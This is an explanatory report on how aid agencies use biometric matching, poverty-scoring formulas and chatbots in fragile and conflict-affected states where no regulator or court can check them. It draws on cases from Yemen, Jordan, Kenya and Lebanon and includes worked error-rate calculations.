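# Governing AI where states lack functioning oversight institutions

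## What does it mean for AI to be used where oversight institutions do not function?

Fragile and conflict-affected settings are places where war or weak government leaves the state unable or unwilling to perform basic functions. Aid agencies, governments, contractors and armed forces in these places use a good deal of software to match fingerprints, estimate which families are poorest, forecast where people will flee and, lately, draft answers to refugees' questions. Hardly anyone outside the organisation running the software has the power to check it.

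An oversight institution is a body, such as a regulator, court, ombudsman or audit office, that can inspect a system, order changes to it and give redress. In the 2010s the Dutch Tax Administration used a self-learning model to pick childcare-benefit claims for extra fraud checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority obtained the records, declared the use of nationality unlawful in 2020 and fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in 2021. The government resigned over the wider scandal and set compensation at a minimum of €30,000 for each wrongly accused parent. These remedies came late, because the country's highest administrative court had backed the tax office's harsh repayment demands until 2019, and by then thousands of families were in debt. But a mother in Yemen whom an agency drops from a food list has no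 such institution to turn to, and at best can call a hotline that the same agency runs.

### Six ways an institution can be missing

"No functioning oversight" covers several quite different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another.

- There may be no law. Afghanistan has never had a general data protection law, so even a willing Afghan judge would have little to apply to an organisation that misused a fingerprint database.
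- A law may exist that nobody enforces. Lebanon passed rules on personal data in 2018 but created no independent authority to police them.
- The regulator may be captured, meaning that the people it should police control it. Kenya is the nearest example in the recent literature, though an imperfect one. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, describe networks of accounts that pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images during the 2024 tax protests, while the government shut down the internet. They do not show that any particular Kenyan regulator was captured, and the state's own human rights commission went on recording detentions. What the case does establish is the conflict of interest: a regulator would have had to act against its own government.
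- Rival authorities may each claim to govern. In Yemen the Houthi movement has held the capital, Sana'a, since 2014 and rules most of the population, while the internationally recognised government works from Aden. An agency that registers people on both sides of the front line deals with two sets of officials, and neither can inspect the whole database.
- A foreign army may be in charge. The International Court of Justice treats the West Bank as territory under Israeli occupation. Palestinian officials have no authority over the face-recognition cameras that Israeli soldiers use at checkpoints there, and a resident who wants to challenge one must go to the courts of the occupying state.
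- The state may work, but not for refugees. Bangladesh has courts, an audit office and a civil service. It has not joined the 1951 Refugee Convention, however, and gives no refugee status in law to the roughly one million Rohingya who fled there from Myanmar. Few of them could realistically bring a complaint about a registration record before a Bangladeshi judge.

Aid officials call the Houthis a de facto authority, meaning a group that governs territory without wide recognition as its lawful government. The Taliban in Afghanistan are another, although Russia recognised them in 2025. Aid agencies have to deal with such groups to get anything done, and the terms are often unclear. In its new strategy for fragile settings, the World Bank (2026) promised to update its internal guidance on de facto governments to clarify roles and requirements.

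The six situations overlap, and fragile places differ a great deal in technical capacity. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026) drew on more than thirty interviews for *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* and found that weak data protection, limited enforcement and high corruption are common in these places. They also note that some of these states are fairly rich and have strong digital capacity. These states may be more worrying, because their governments can run sophisticated surveillance with nobody to check it.

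The distinctions matter most for anyone trying to help. Donors can pay lawyers to draft a missing statute, but funding a captured regulator could do harm by strengthening an office the government already controls. Funding a Yemeni data protection authority would not settle which Yemeni government it should belong to.

### How many people live in such places

Nobody counts the people who lack a working regulator. The nearest substitutes are fragility figures, which international lenders and donors compile for other reasons.

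The broadest count comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025) covers 177 countries and territories and rates fragility in 61 of them as "high" or "extreme". Those 61 are home to about 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and to 72% of the world's extreme poor. The World Bank's count is narrower. A June 2025 Bank report put the population of fragile and conflict-affected economies at about one billion, according to Down To Earth's *Cost of conflicts*.

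The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* named 38 places, mixing countries at war with countries that only had weak institutions. In July 2026 the Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) split these into two independent lists. One names 24 countries in which at least a fifth of the population lives in districts with elevated conflict deaths. The other names countries that score below 3.0 on the Bank's own rating of policies and institutions. The second list is more relevant to oversight, but it covers only countries that qualify for the Bank's cheapest finance, which is meant mainly for poor countries. A country that does not qualify cannot appear on it, even if its regulator does not function.

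These lists include some places with functioning oversight institutions and omit others where people lack them. Nigeria was on the 38-place list, yet its consumer protection regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024. Ukraine was also on it, although the OECD rates its overall fragility as medium to low because its political institutions have held up during the war. Kenya and Bangladesh, which host some of the largest refugee camps in the world, were not on it. The estimate of one to two billion people therefore gives a fair idea of scale but does not reliably identify who has nobody to complain to.

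### Who runs the systems, and which systems

The deployers best known to outsiders are aid agencies, including the Red Cross, non-governmental organisations, and UN bodies such as the refugee agency UNHCR and the World Food Programme (WFP). Governments run welfare and identity systems, often with foreign loans. Contractors build and host the software for both aid agencies and governments. Armed forces and armed groups run their own systems.

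Financing rules sometimes decide which of these ends up in charge. The World Bank explains that when a country has no representative on its Board of Governors, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries can, under its founding articles, finance projects only through public international organisations. In practice, this tends to make a UN body the operator, and national courts generally cannot hear claims against it because it has legal immunity.

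The software falls into about five kinds. Identity matching compares a fingerprint, iris or face with stored records; UNHCR uses it to check that nobody registers twice. Eligibility scoring ranks households by estimated poverty; UNHCR and WFP have used it to choose which refugee families in Lebanon receive cash. Data platforms combine registration, delivery and payment records, and private companies often supply them. WFP, for instance, signed a partnership in 2019 with the American data-analytics firm Palantir.

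Forecasting and mapping are a fourth kind, which agencies were keen to display in 2026. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes a UN initiative called Disha, whose partners include Google and the consultancy McKinsey. One Disha project analyses anonymised mobile phone data to see where people go in a disaster. Another compares satellite images from before and after events such as the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela to estimate building damage. Annan's *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026) describes a related tool at the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large non-governmental organisation where Annan is chief research officer. The tool uses satellite imagery to find children who never appeared in a census, so that vaccinators can reach them. Annan thinks it could find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a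 quarter, but the IRC had not yet started its pilots in Somalia when Annan wrote.

The newest kind is the language-model assistant. The IRC's aprendIA mentors teachers over WhatsApp and, according to Annan, is on track to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026, at about $0.20 per child. UNHCR has built an assistant that helps refugees' lawyers find out which rights apply in a given country. The IRC has also tested an assistant for Signpost, its information service for displaced people. Signpost has reached 20 million users.

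Some of these uses raise few questions like the Dutch ones. WFP is preparing to field-test an all-terrain truck that a driver can steer from a safe distance. It could hurt someone, but nobody will lose a ration because of how it classifies them. A legal assistant that misleads a refugee's lawyer is more serious, and a list that decides who gets food is more serious still. In *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, the first paper of the SAFE AI assurance project, McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve write that AI now affects who receives aid, who is flagged and who is excluded, and that the aid sector as a whole has no arrangements for governing those decisions. Most of the examples that agencies advertised in 2026 have less serious consequences. Agencies still choose who gets cash or food largely with older, simpler tools.

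### Why a regression belongs in the same discussion

Many eligibility scores are ordinary regressions, a technique statisticians have used for well over a century. An agency surveys a few thousand households in detail and measures what they spend. It then fits an equation that predicts spending from traits that are easy to observe:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

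Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted spending, each $x$ is a trait such as the number of children, and each $\beta$ is the weight the fitting procedure gives to that trait. In this method, called a proxy means test, the agency applies the equation to everyone else and helps the households whose predicted spending falls below a cut-off.

In a made-up example, a formula estimates a family's monthly spending per person by starting at $90, subtracting $6 for each child and adding $15 if an adult finished secondary school. A family with four children and no adult who finished secondary school scores $66. If the cut-off is $65, the family gets nothing, even if it actually spends $40 per person. Real formulas have many more terms but still misclassify a sizeable share of families.

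The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave some uses of linear regression outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. That distinction matters little to a family refused a ration. Whether a linear regression or a neural network sorts the households, people chose the cut-off and decided how many wrongful refusals were tolerable, and the family may want to know why it was refused and whom it can ask to review the decision.

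A simple regression differs from more complex systems mainly in how easy it is to inspect. Its weights fit on one page, and an auditor with a pocket calculator could recheck any family's score. Nobody can do that with a face matcher or a language model. An oversight body that cannot get an agency to hand over a regression's thirty weights is unlikely to do better with a system that has billions, so the simple formula is a useful test of an oversight arrangement.

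### Who answers for the data, and who agreed

Under data protection law, the data controller should answer such questions. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. A company that merely stores the data on the controller's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties.

In a refugee camp, it quickly becomes unclear who is responsible for a family's data. UNHCR may register the family, WFP may use the same list to hand out food, the host state may hold a copy, and a contractor may run the servers. Each can plausibly claim that another is responsible. In the EU, a regulator can decide which of them is the data controller. Where there is no regulator, the answer depends on agreements between the organisations, and the family is not a party to them.

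Operators sometimes reply that the family agreed. Consent is free and informed when a person understands what the organisation will do with the data and can refuse without losing something they need. People asked for a fingerprint in exchange for food usually can't refuse in this way, however good the explanation. The Red Cross's handbook on data protection warns that consent is often an unsafe basis for aid work for this reason. Annan, who wants much more AI in aid, concedes that people in crisis "have the least power to refuse a technology". Agencies can rely on other grounds, such as a person's vital interests or the agency's public mandate. But then the agency itself decides whether its use of the data is necessary, a decision that a regulator would normally check.

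### What the aid cuts change

The money for all this has shrunk fast. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record, the OECD (2026) reported in April. The OECD's fuller June report, *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure (net aid), attributes 70% of the 2025 decline to the United States and projects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8% in 2025. Core funding for UN organisations is on course to be about 31% lower in 2026 than in 2024. UNHCR asked for $8.5 billion for 2026 and had raised $2.9 billion by November, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

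The same OECD projections show aid for government and civil society, which covers courts and public administration, falling by 39.8% between 2024 and 2026. Much of the drop reflects cuts to Ukraine, so the figure overstates the loss elsewhere. Even so, donors are not stepping in to build better institutions where existing ones are weak.

Funding cuts make automation more attractive to agencies and donors. An agency with fewer staff wants each of them to handle more people. An agency that can feed only half its list needs a quick way to choose the half, which favours scoring. Donors who are wary of waste also like systems that are supposed to catch double claims. Annan openly argues that because governments are retreating and about 260 million people need help, tools that reach more of them for less money are a moral matter. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to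 reach more people in crisis* reports that the organisation now uses AI in 20 projects.

It is harder to say how much the cuts caused the adoption. Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, reports a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses, in which 75% of aid workers used AI daily or weekly. That was up only five points on the year before, and a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it. Only 9% worked for organisations that had integrated AI widely, and 23% for organisations with a formal AI policy, each up one point. So individual aid workers have taken up chatbots regardless of the budget crisis, while their employers have moved slowly. The gap was widest in local organisations. They had the highest share of daily users, but only 13% of them had a policy, compared with 39% of UN agencies.

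In the IRC's six-month trial of the Signpost assistant in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, moderators and protection officers scored its answers for safety, for putting the client first, and for sensitivity to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because nearly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. That was the right decision, and the IRC deserves credit for publishing the failure rate. But this safeguard depends on paid moderators, and no outside body obliges the IRC, or a poorer organisation copying its tool, to keep them when money is short.

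## How does biometric registration work in aid operations, and what goes wrong?

Aid agencies used software to identify people long before they tried chatbots. In the early 2000s UNHCR began scanning the irises of Afghan refugees about to return home from Pakistan, to catch people who took their aid, came back and registered again. At the time the agency expected to use biometrics sparingly, because they were costly and technically complex. By 2010 they were official policy for refugee registration, as Holloway, Al Masri and Abu Yahia (2021) recount in *Digital identity, biometrics and inclusion in humanitarian responses to refugee crises*. WFP has its own registration system, SCOPE.

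### How the matching works

At enrolment, a staff member photographs a person's face or iris, or scans their fingerprints. Software turns the image into a biometric template, a numerical code for matching, and the agency stores it with the person's other details.

Two scans of the same finger never come out quite the same, because the angle, the light and the dust differ each time. So the software cannot look for an identical code, as a website does with a password. It calculates how far apart two templates $X$ and $Y$ are and declares a match if the distance is below a threshold $t$:

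$$D(X, Y) < t$$

Biometric templates are also hard to protect. A website can store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and compare hashes when someone logs in. Swissinfo's *Biometrics in humanitarian action* explains that this fails for fingerprints because two slightly different scans of one finger produce completely different hashes. Agencies have therefore typically kept templates in a readable form.

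Agencies use the comparison in two ways. Deduplication compares a new registrant with everyone already in the database to find double registrations. It happens once per person but may take a million comparisons. A one-to-one check happens each time the person later collects aid, at a food distribution or a cash machine, and compares them with the single record they say is theirs.

### What small error rates add up to

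The software can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match it treats two people as one, and in a false rejection it fails to recognise someone already registered.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a database holds a million records and the software wrongly matches strangers once in a million comparisons. Each new registrant then draws, on average, one false match:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$$

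The chance of at least one false match is about 63%, so most honest newcomers would set off an alarm. An agency that built the whole list from nothing would compare about 500 billion pairs of people and get roughly 500,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to settle each of them. The number of false matches per newcomer grows in step with the database:

| False match rate per comparison | 10,000 records | 100,000 records | 1 million records |
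|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

At distribution, the bigger worry is false rejection. If the software wrongly rejects people in 1% of 500,000 collections, it turns people away 5,000 times. Where staff can override the machine or let people try again, most of those rejected lose a few minutes. Otherwise they go home without food. The errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, since someone with worn fingertips this month will have them next month too.

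People choose the threshold, and a stricter one gives fewer false matches but more false rejections. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, using photographs of 942 people taken with cheap phones during a field project in Ethiopia. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the software failed to recognise the right person 5.7% of the time. Allowing one false match in 1,000 cut that to 4.0%. These rates may be tolerable for a one-to-one check with a fallback, but they are unworkable for deduplicating a large database, because even at the stricter setting a search of a million records would return about a hundred false matches.

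Their fingerprint test went much worse. The prints came from 119 people in Ghana, and dirt and dust often built up on the scanners. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 40%, while random guessing would give 50%. The researchers used a ready-made model without tuning it to the data, so the commercial systems that agencies buy should do far better. Still, an agency cannot assume that a system will match its vendor's laboratory results in dusty field conditions.

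Using several fingers or both irises greatly reduces errors. Suppose, again for illustration, that one finger gives a false match once in 1,000 comparisons and a false rejection 0.5% of the time. If the software requires two fingers to match, and their errors are independent, the false match rate falls to one in a million while false rejections rise only to about 1%. At distribution, the agency can instead accept a match on either finger. This nearly eliminates false rejections, and an impostor's chance of passing is still only about one in 500. The true gain is smaller because real errors are not independent. A bricklayer who has worn down one fingertip, for example, has usually worn down the others.

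People who want to register twice make deduplication harder still. Many systems handle false rejections by letting the user try again, which works when the user wants to be recognised. But EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) point out in *Janus* that people registering a second time may be trying to evade detection.

Fingerprint scanners also fail more often for manual labourers and old people, and iris cameras for people with eye conditions. Some agencies have a fallback, such as a bank card or a relative's fingerprint. But Holloway and colleagues write that when a scan fails, the person is typically accused of fraud before anyone questions the machine.

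### A central database or a card

A one-to-one check does not need a central database, because the agency can write the template onto a smart card, give the card to its owner and keep no copy. At each distribution, a reader compares the person's fingerprint with the template on the card. Someone who steals a card gets only its owner's template, and there is no central set of templates for an army or a hacker to take.

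The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) biometrics policy (ICRC, 2019) allows biometric checks on aid recipients only if each person holds their own biometric template and the organisation keeps no database of templates. Before using biometrics, staff must establish that nothing else would achieve the purpose. The ICRC may not make biometrics a condition of service, and if someone objects, it must help them without a scan. It will give biometric data to a government only if five conditions are all met, including that the transfer serves somebody's vital interest and that the person whose data is shared knows of the transfer and does not object.

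The policy still allows the ICRC to use photographs to trace missing people, and DNA and fingerprints to identify the dead. The ICRC may also temporarily take over another agency's biometric system where people would otherwise lose their aid. Oxfam reached a similar position after imposing a moratorium on its own use of biometrics in 2015. Its 2021 policy permits them under conditions.

The card has one large drawback. The ICRC cannot use it to detect people who register twice, because they won't show the card they got the first time. Catching them with biometrics requires a central database to compare against. Agencies that refuse to build one have to accept some duplicates or rely on identity papers and local committees.

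Researchers have been trying to escape this choice. In one version of the Janus system, which EdalatNejad and colleagues designed with the ICRC, the software splits each template into two strings of numbers that look random on their own. The local registration office stores one and a distant ICRC office stores the other. When someone new registers, the two offices' computers run a joint calculation that shows the local office only whether the person is already enrolled. If soldiers seize the local office, the distant one can refuse to take part, and the captured half is useless. The system was designed for programmes of around 10,000 people, which covers most of the ICRC's but falls far short of a national refugee register. It also assumes that the two offices will not pool their halves. Both belong to the ICRC, so the system protects well against theft but still requires trust in the organisation.

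Stragapede and colleagues tested a lighter method that runs on a phone. It takes the numbers in a template seven at a time and combines each group into one new number, using secret coefficients and exponents that differ for each person:

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i \, v_i^{e_i}$$

Here each $v_i$ is a number from the template, and each $c_i$ and $e_i$ is a secret coefficient or exponent. The groups can overlap, and more overlap preserves accuracy but gives a thief more equations for reconstructing the original. The researchers assumed that the thief had stolen the phone and every secret on it. Their attack recovered 98% of the face templates with the greatest overlap, but almost none with somewhat less. That reduction in overlap lowered the share of searches that put the right person first only from 98.1% to 96.5%. An attacker who collects several protected copies of the same face has more success,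 so the method is safest when agencies do not reuse one scan across many programmes. *xDup* (2026) applies another cryptographic technique, which finds the entries that lists have in common, to deduplication for humanitarian organisations.

### Yemen

In August 2019, the month the ICRC adopted its policy, WFP reached an agreement with Yemen's Houthi authorities after the best-known dispute over who should hold aid recipients' biometrics.

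WFP was feeding more than 10 million people a month in Yemen and relied on local partners to distribute the food. *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington) reports that in December 2018 WFP found food in Houthi areas was being systematically diverted through a partner connected to the Houthi authorities. WFP then pressed harder for biometric registration, which it already used in areas under the internationally recognised government. According to the article's sources, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people in early April 2019, after realising that the new system bypassed their supervision.

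The Houthis wanted the Social Welfare Fund, an agency based in Sana'a, to run the process. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, who headed their Supreme Revolutionary Committee, said WFP was violating Yemeni law by insisting on control of the data. He said the Houthis had offered alternatives, including cards for recipients and cash in place of food. He also wanted an independent investigation, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the Houthis' enemies in the war, were among WFP's donors.

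In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended food aid in Sana'a city, which affected 850,000 people. It continued nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers. It offered to resume food aid as soon as the Houthis agreed to biometric registration and an independent exercise to identify recipients.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. The Houthi proposal would have let authorities linked to the diverting partner supervise the check on diversion. Under WFP's plan, an international organisation with legal immunity would have held the biometrics of millions of Yemenis, and no Yemeni body could have inspected them. A working regulator could have taken custody of the data or audited WFP's handling of it, but Yemen had rival governments and no body that both parties trusted. The outcome therefore depended on which side could hold out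 longer, while families in Sana'a went without rations.

Whether WFP was right to suspend aid is harder to judge. Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development told Welsh (2019), in *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*, that an agency should withhold aid if it believes nothing will get through without a biometric system. But if half is getting through, suspension takes food from people who were receiving it. WFP alleged systematic theft, but it did not claim that nothing arrived. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group told Welsh that both sides in the war had diverted aid and that civilians lost out before and after the decision.

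Biometrics could have dealt with only part of the problem. Checking fingerprints when food is handed over makes it harder for a partner to invent recipients and sell their rations. It doesn't prevent checkpoints from holding up food trucks, as WFP said happened to 160 trucks in April 2019, or armed men from taking a family's ration on the way home.

Despite the August agreement, the system was still not running in Houthi areas eight months after the suspension, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*. A Houthi official still said WFP's demand for control of the data was illegal, and UN officials planned to scale down the whole operation because working conditions had become so bad. In December 2023 WFP paused general food distribution throughout the Houthi-held areas, citing a shortage of money and its failure to agree with the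 authorities on a smaller programme for the neediest.

### Refugees in Jordan

Jordan is close to a best case for biometric aid. The country is stable, and one of its banks had put iris cameras in cash machines by 2008, before the Syrian war began. Refugees outside the camps collect cash by looking into the camera. The system checks the iris against UNHCR's database, and the machine pays out.

Holloway and colleagues interviewed 45 refugees remotely in early 2021. Twenty-nine preferred an ordinary bank card, ten preferred the iris scan, and six gave no preference because they felt they had no choice. The card appealed partly because a relative could use it. One interviewee could not collect aid for a husband who had had heart surgery, because the machine accepted only his eyes. Others described bringing chairs for the queue, or waiting until the cash machine was in the shade because sunlight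 interfered with the camera. Those who preferred the iris scan did not understand the card, or feared losing it or its code.

Most interviewees volunteered through a Facebook group, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints. But an October 2020 monitoring survey also found that half the respondents needed an average of four to seven attempts to scan their iris and withdraw their money. That is three to six failures for each success, far above the 1% in the worked example. Some of those failures came from the often weak internet connection rather than from matching errors. A member of the aid consortium that runs the payments also told the researchers that many refugees came outside their allotted dates, when their accounts were empty.

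UNHCR had found in 2016 that 95.5% of recipients were satisfied with how they got their cash. The two findings are compatible, because someone can be satisfied with receiving money and still prefer a card. People may also be reluctant to criticise the system. Some interviewees said they would not report problems to UNHCR for fear it would cut them off, and one preferred to "wait two hours instead of losing it". When others complained to the bank, its manager blamed UNHCR.

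Staff gave none of the 45 people any explanation for the scans except that they were standard procedure. A complaints line can do little for people who don't know what data the agency holds and are afraid to call.

### Kenyans in the refugee database

In Kenya, biometric matching mostly worked, and the harm came from how officials interpreted a match. The Dadaab refugee camps, near the Somali border, opened in 1991. During the droughts that followed, many Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity went there for food, and parents registered their children as refugees. Human Rights Watch (2025) puts the number of Kenyans affected at about 40,000. Some stayed only a few hours. After 2007, the records included fingerprints.

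Kenyans must apply for a national identity card at 18. The authorities check each applicant's fingerprints against the refugee list and refuse anyone who appears on it. In 2016 the government took over refugee registration, and UNHCR gave it access to the database without telling the people in it. UNHCR had gathered the fingerprints to manage refugees and stop food fraud, so the state's use of them to decide who was Kenyan was function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the original one.

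Human Rights Watch interviewed 16 people whom the authorities had refused identity cards. None could legally work, open a bank account or buy a SIM card, which is needed for mobile money in Kenya. One man finished a college course but could not graduate, because he needed an identity card to hire the gown. People had no procedure for asking UNHCR to delete a record. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, describes a man who tried to clear his name at a 2019 vetting, but officials turned him down because the system had recorded his prints as "deformed fingers".

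Haki na Sheria, a rights group in the town of Garissa, went to court with three of those affected in August 2021. In January 2025, the High Court of Kenya held in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) that a false registration made out of desperation could not deprive anyone of citizenship. The judge declared two of the three individual petitioners citizens and gave the authorities 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone whom vetting committees had already cleared. By the petitioners' count, that was more than 19,000 people in two counties. He also ordered the government to restart vetting for the rest.

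The judge ruled against the petitioners on two points. He refused to declare anyone a citizen before vetting, which leaves thousands dependent on a process that had already stalled. He also rejected the claim that UNHCR, which took no part in the case, violated their rights by handing over the data, saying they had not proved a specific breach. He described UNHCR and the government's refugee department as "like twin brothers or sisters" who share information for planning.

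The ruling seems to have helped some people. The man with the unreadable fingerprints got his card in 2025, as did two others whom The Elephant interviewed. But in April 2026 Kenya's refugee commissioner said the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and was still working on 26,000 (Okata 2026, *Stateless at Home*). Officials promised Adan Gure a card within three months when he passed vetting in 2020, and he was still waiting. Kenya has a constitution, working courts and a determined local group with lawyers, yet the remedy took more than three years to win and was incomplete over a year later.

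### Do biometrics reduce fraud?

Agencies often justify these costs by saying that biometrics reduce fraud. Holloway and colleagues found little public evidence for this. One informant told them of studies in which biometrics cut fraud by 20% of the value distributed, but those studies are not public. Another said that agencies often do not know how much fraud they had before, so they cannot say whether it fell.

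One of the few published figures on duplicate registration comes from Ethiopia, where fewer than 500 of more than 500,000 refugees (less than 0.1%) were found to have registered twice. If each duplicate drew a ration worth a hypothetical $15 a month, removing 500 of them would save $90,000 a year. Biometric registration in Kenya reportedly cost $5.14 million. The comparison is rough and may understate the benefit of biometrics, because people who know that an agency scans irises may not try to register twice.

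A drop in the number of recipients after a biometric check is weak evidence of fraud, because it includes both duplicates that the agency removed and eligible people who were ill, away or frightened on the day. Refugees in Uganda welcomed such checks because they expected less cheating to mean more aid for everyone else. Holloway and colleagues write that, in practice, agencies have used the checks to reduce total aid.

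Most aid fraud by value happens in procurement, which biometric checks on recipients don't cover. The case for biometrics is strongest in places like Yemen, where an agency cannot watch its own distributors and needs proof that each ration reached a real person. A biometric template stored on a card can supply most of that proof, but a corrupt partner could still enrol the same accomplices under several names, which only deduplication would catch.

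Identity checks help prevent fraud, but banks also need them to know whom they are paying, and countries that resettle refugees want to be sure who is arriving. A less intrusive method than biometrics is often enough. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) uses iris scans in refugee camps as its worked example and suggests that a simple code may be effective enough at less risk. Most of the refugees interviewed in Jordan wanted a card and a PIN.

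Agencies could settle much of the argument by publishing how many duplicate registrations they confirmed and how many honest people they turned away in each programme. A regulator could require this, but many of the places where these systems run have no regulator.

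## How do formulas decide who receives aid, and how often are they wrong?

A fingerprint match can confirm that a woman is the person on an agency's list, but someone must first decide whether she belongs on it. WFP asked the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research institute in Berlin, to examine how its offices make that decision. GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2026) distinguishes targeting (finding the people a programme should serve) from prioritisation (choosing among them when there isn't enough money for all of them). The number of people facing acute hunger in the countries where WFP works has more than doubled since 2019, while funding has fallen, so WFP now turns away many people it recognises as hungry. Agencies use much the same formulas for targeting and prioritisation.

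### Building the formula

To find poor households with a proxy means test, aid agencies interview a sample of households about their spending, then predict everyone else's from easily checked traits. Interviewing every household would be slow, since a full spending interview takes between one and a half and three hours, according to *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of WFP's food aid in Lebanon. People who know that aid depends on their answers also have a reason to understate their spending.

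UNHCR and WFP have chosen Syrian refugee families in Lebanon this way since 2016. Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, describe the 2018 model, which steered more than $380 million of aid a year. In April and May 2018, interviewers recorded the spending of 4,364 households. The researchers matched each household to its record in UNHCR's registration database, which holds ages, schooling, former occupations, districts and disabilities. They then searched for the weights that best predicted spending, using a technique called the lasso:

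$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \log y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j x_{ij} \Big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} |\beta_j| \le \lambda$$

Here $y_i$ is household $i$'s actual monthly spending per person, and the $x$s and $\beta$s are traits and weights, as before. The first part is ordinary regression, which finds the weights that minimize prediction errors. Without the cap $\lambda$, it gives some weight to every trait and partly fits chance patterns in the sample, so its predictions are worse for households outside the sample. The cap limits the total size of the weights and pushes the weights on less useful traits to zero. The researchers chose the cap by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the sample and testing it on the rest.

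Once the weights are fixed, a computer scores every registered family, including the great majority that nobody interviewed. The agency ranks families from lowest to highest predicted spending and gives aid in that order until the money runs out.

Designers of a formula can easily overlook the effect of existing aid. A family that already receives $175 a month in aid will spend more than it otherwise would. Without a correction, the model would predict higher spending for that family, and the agency would drop it the following year because it had received aid. To prevent this, the researchers included current aid when they fitted the model, then set its weight to zero when they scored families for the programme.

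The formula will still be wrong about many families. Two households with the same size, schooling and district get the same score, even if one gets money from a brother abroad. In the WFP evaluation, the best model of spending explained 56% of the variation among households not used to build it, and no model of food consumption explained more than 27%. Refugees are especially hard to rank because most lost their belongings when they fled, so their records look similar.

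### Counting the mistakes

Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive aid whom the agency does not select. Inclusion error is the share of selected people who do not meet the intended criterion.

Suppose a camp has 1,000 households, 400 of them poor, and the agency can help 400. The formula gives 280 places to poor households and 120 to households that are not poor. The exclusion error is 30%, because 120 of the 400 poor households are left out. The inclusion error is also 30%, because 120 of the 400 places go to households that are not poor. The two rates are equal whenever there are as many places as poor households, since each wrongly filled place leaves one poor household out.

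A donor then halves the budget. With 200 places, even a perfect formula would leave out 200 of the 400 poor households. In general:

$$\text{exclusion error} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{places}}{\text{poor households}}$$

| Places | Method | Poor households reached | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Lottery | 160 | 60% | 60% |
| 400 | Formula | 280 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | Perfect formula | 400 | 0% | 0% |
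| 200 | Formula, equally accurate | 140 | 65% | 30% |
| 200 | Perfect formula | 200 | 50% | 0% |

After the cut, the imperfect formula misses 260 poor households, 200 because the budget is too small and 60 because of the formula's mistakes. The inclusion error stays at 30%, so a donor who watches only for waste would see no change in performance, even though the number of poor households going without aid more than doubled.

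### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

The 2018 model aimed to find families spending less than $87 per person a month, roughly half of the refugee population. Of the families it chose, 30.9% spent at least that much (the inclusion error), and it missed 26.7% of the families who spent less (the exclusion error). Choosing families by lottery would have produced an inclusion error of about 50%.

Altındağ and colleagues compared this with a conventional proxy means test, in which staff visit every family and record its housing and belongings. The conventional test did slightly better, at 28.6% and 24.3%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Visiting 200,000 households at $25 each would have cost about $5 million, enough to support more than 2,300 families for a year, which is about the number of additional families the cheaper method would wrongly leave out. A random forest, a more elaborate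 machine-learning method, cut exclusion error to 23.1% but raised inclusion error to 39.1%.

The researchers also arranged a blind test, which few agencies do. In July 2018, interviewers visited 521 households outside the original sample without knowing what the model had predicted for them. The error rates were 29 to 30%, slightly lower than the 31 to 32% the researchers had estimated for the same districts, so the published rates probably don't understate the error.

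A 2004 World Bank review found that a quarter of the aid schemes it examined did worse than handing out money at random. The Lebanese model would rank around the middle of that list. But in a programme with places for half the refugees, it sent 15.3% of the aid to the poorest tenth, while a perfect formula would have sent them 20%. This implies that it missed roughly a quarter of the very poorest families.

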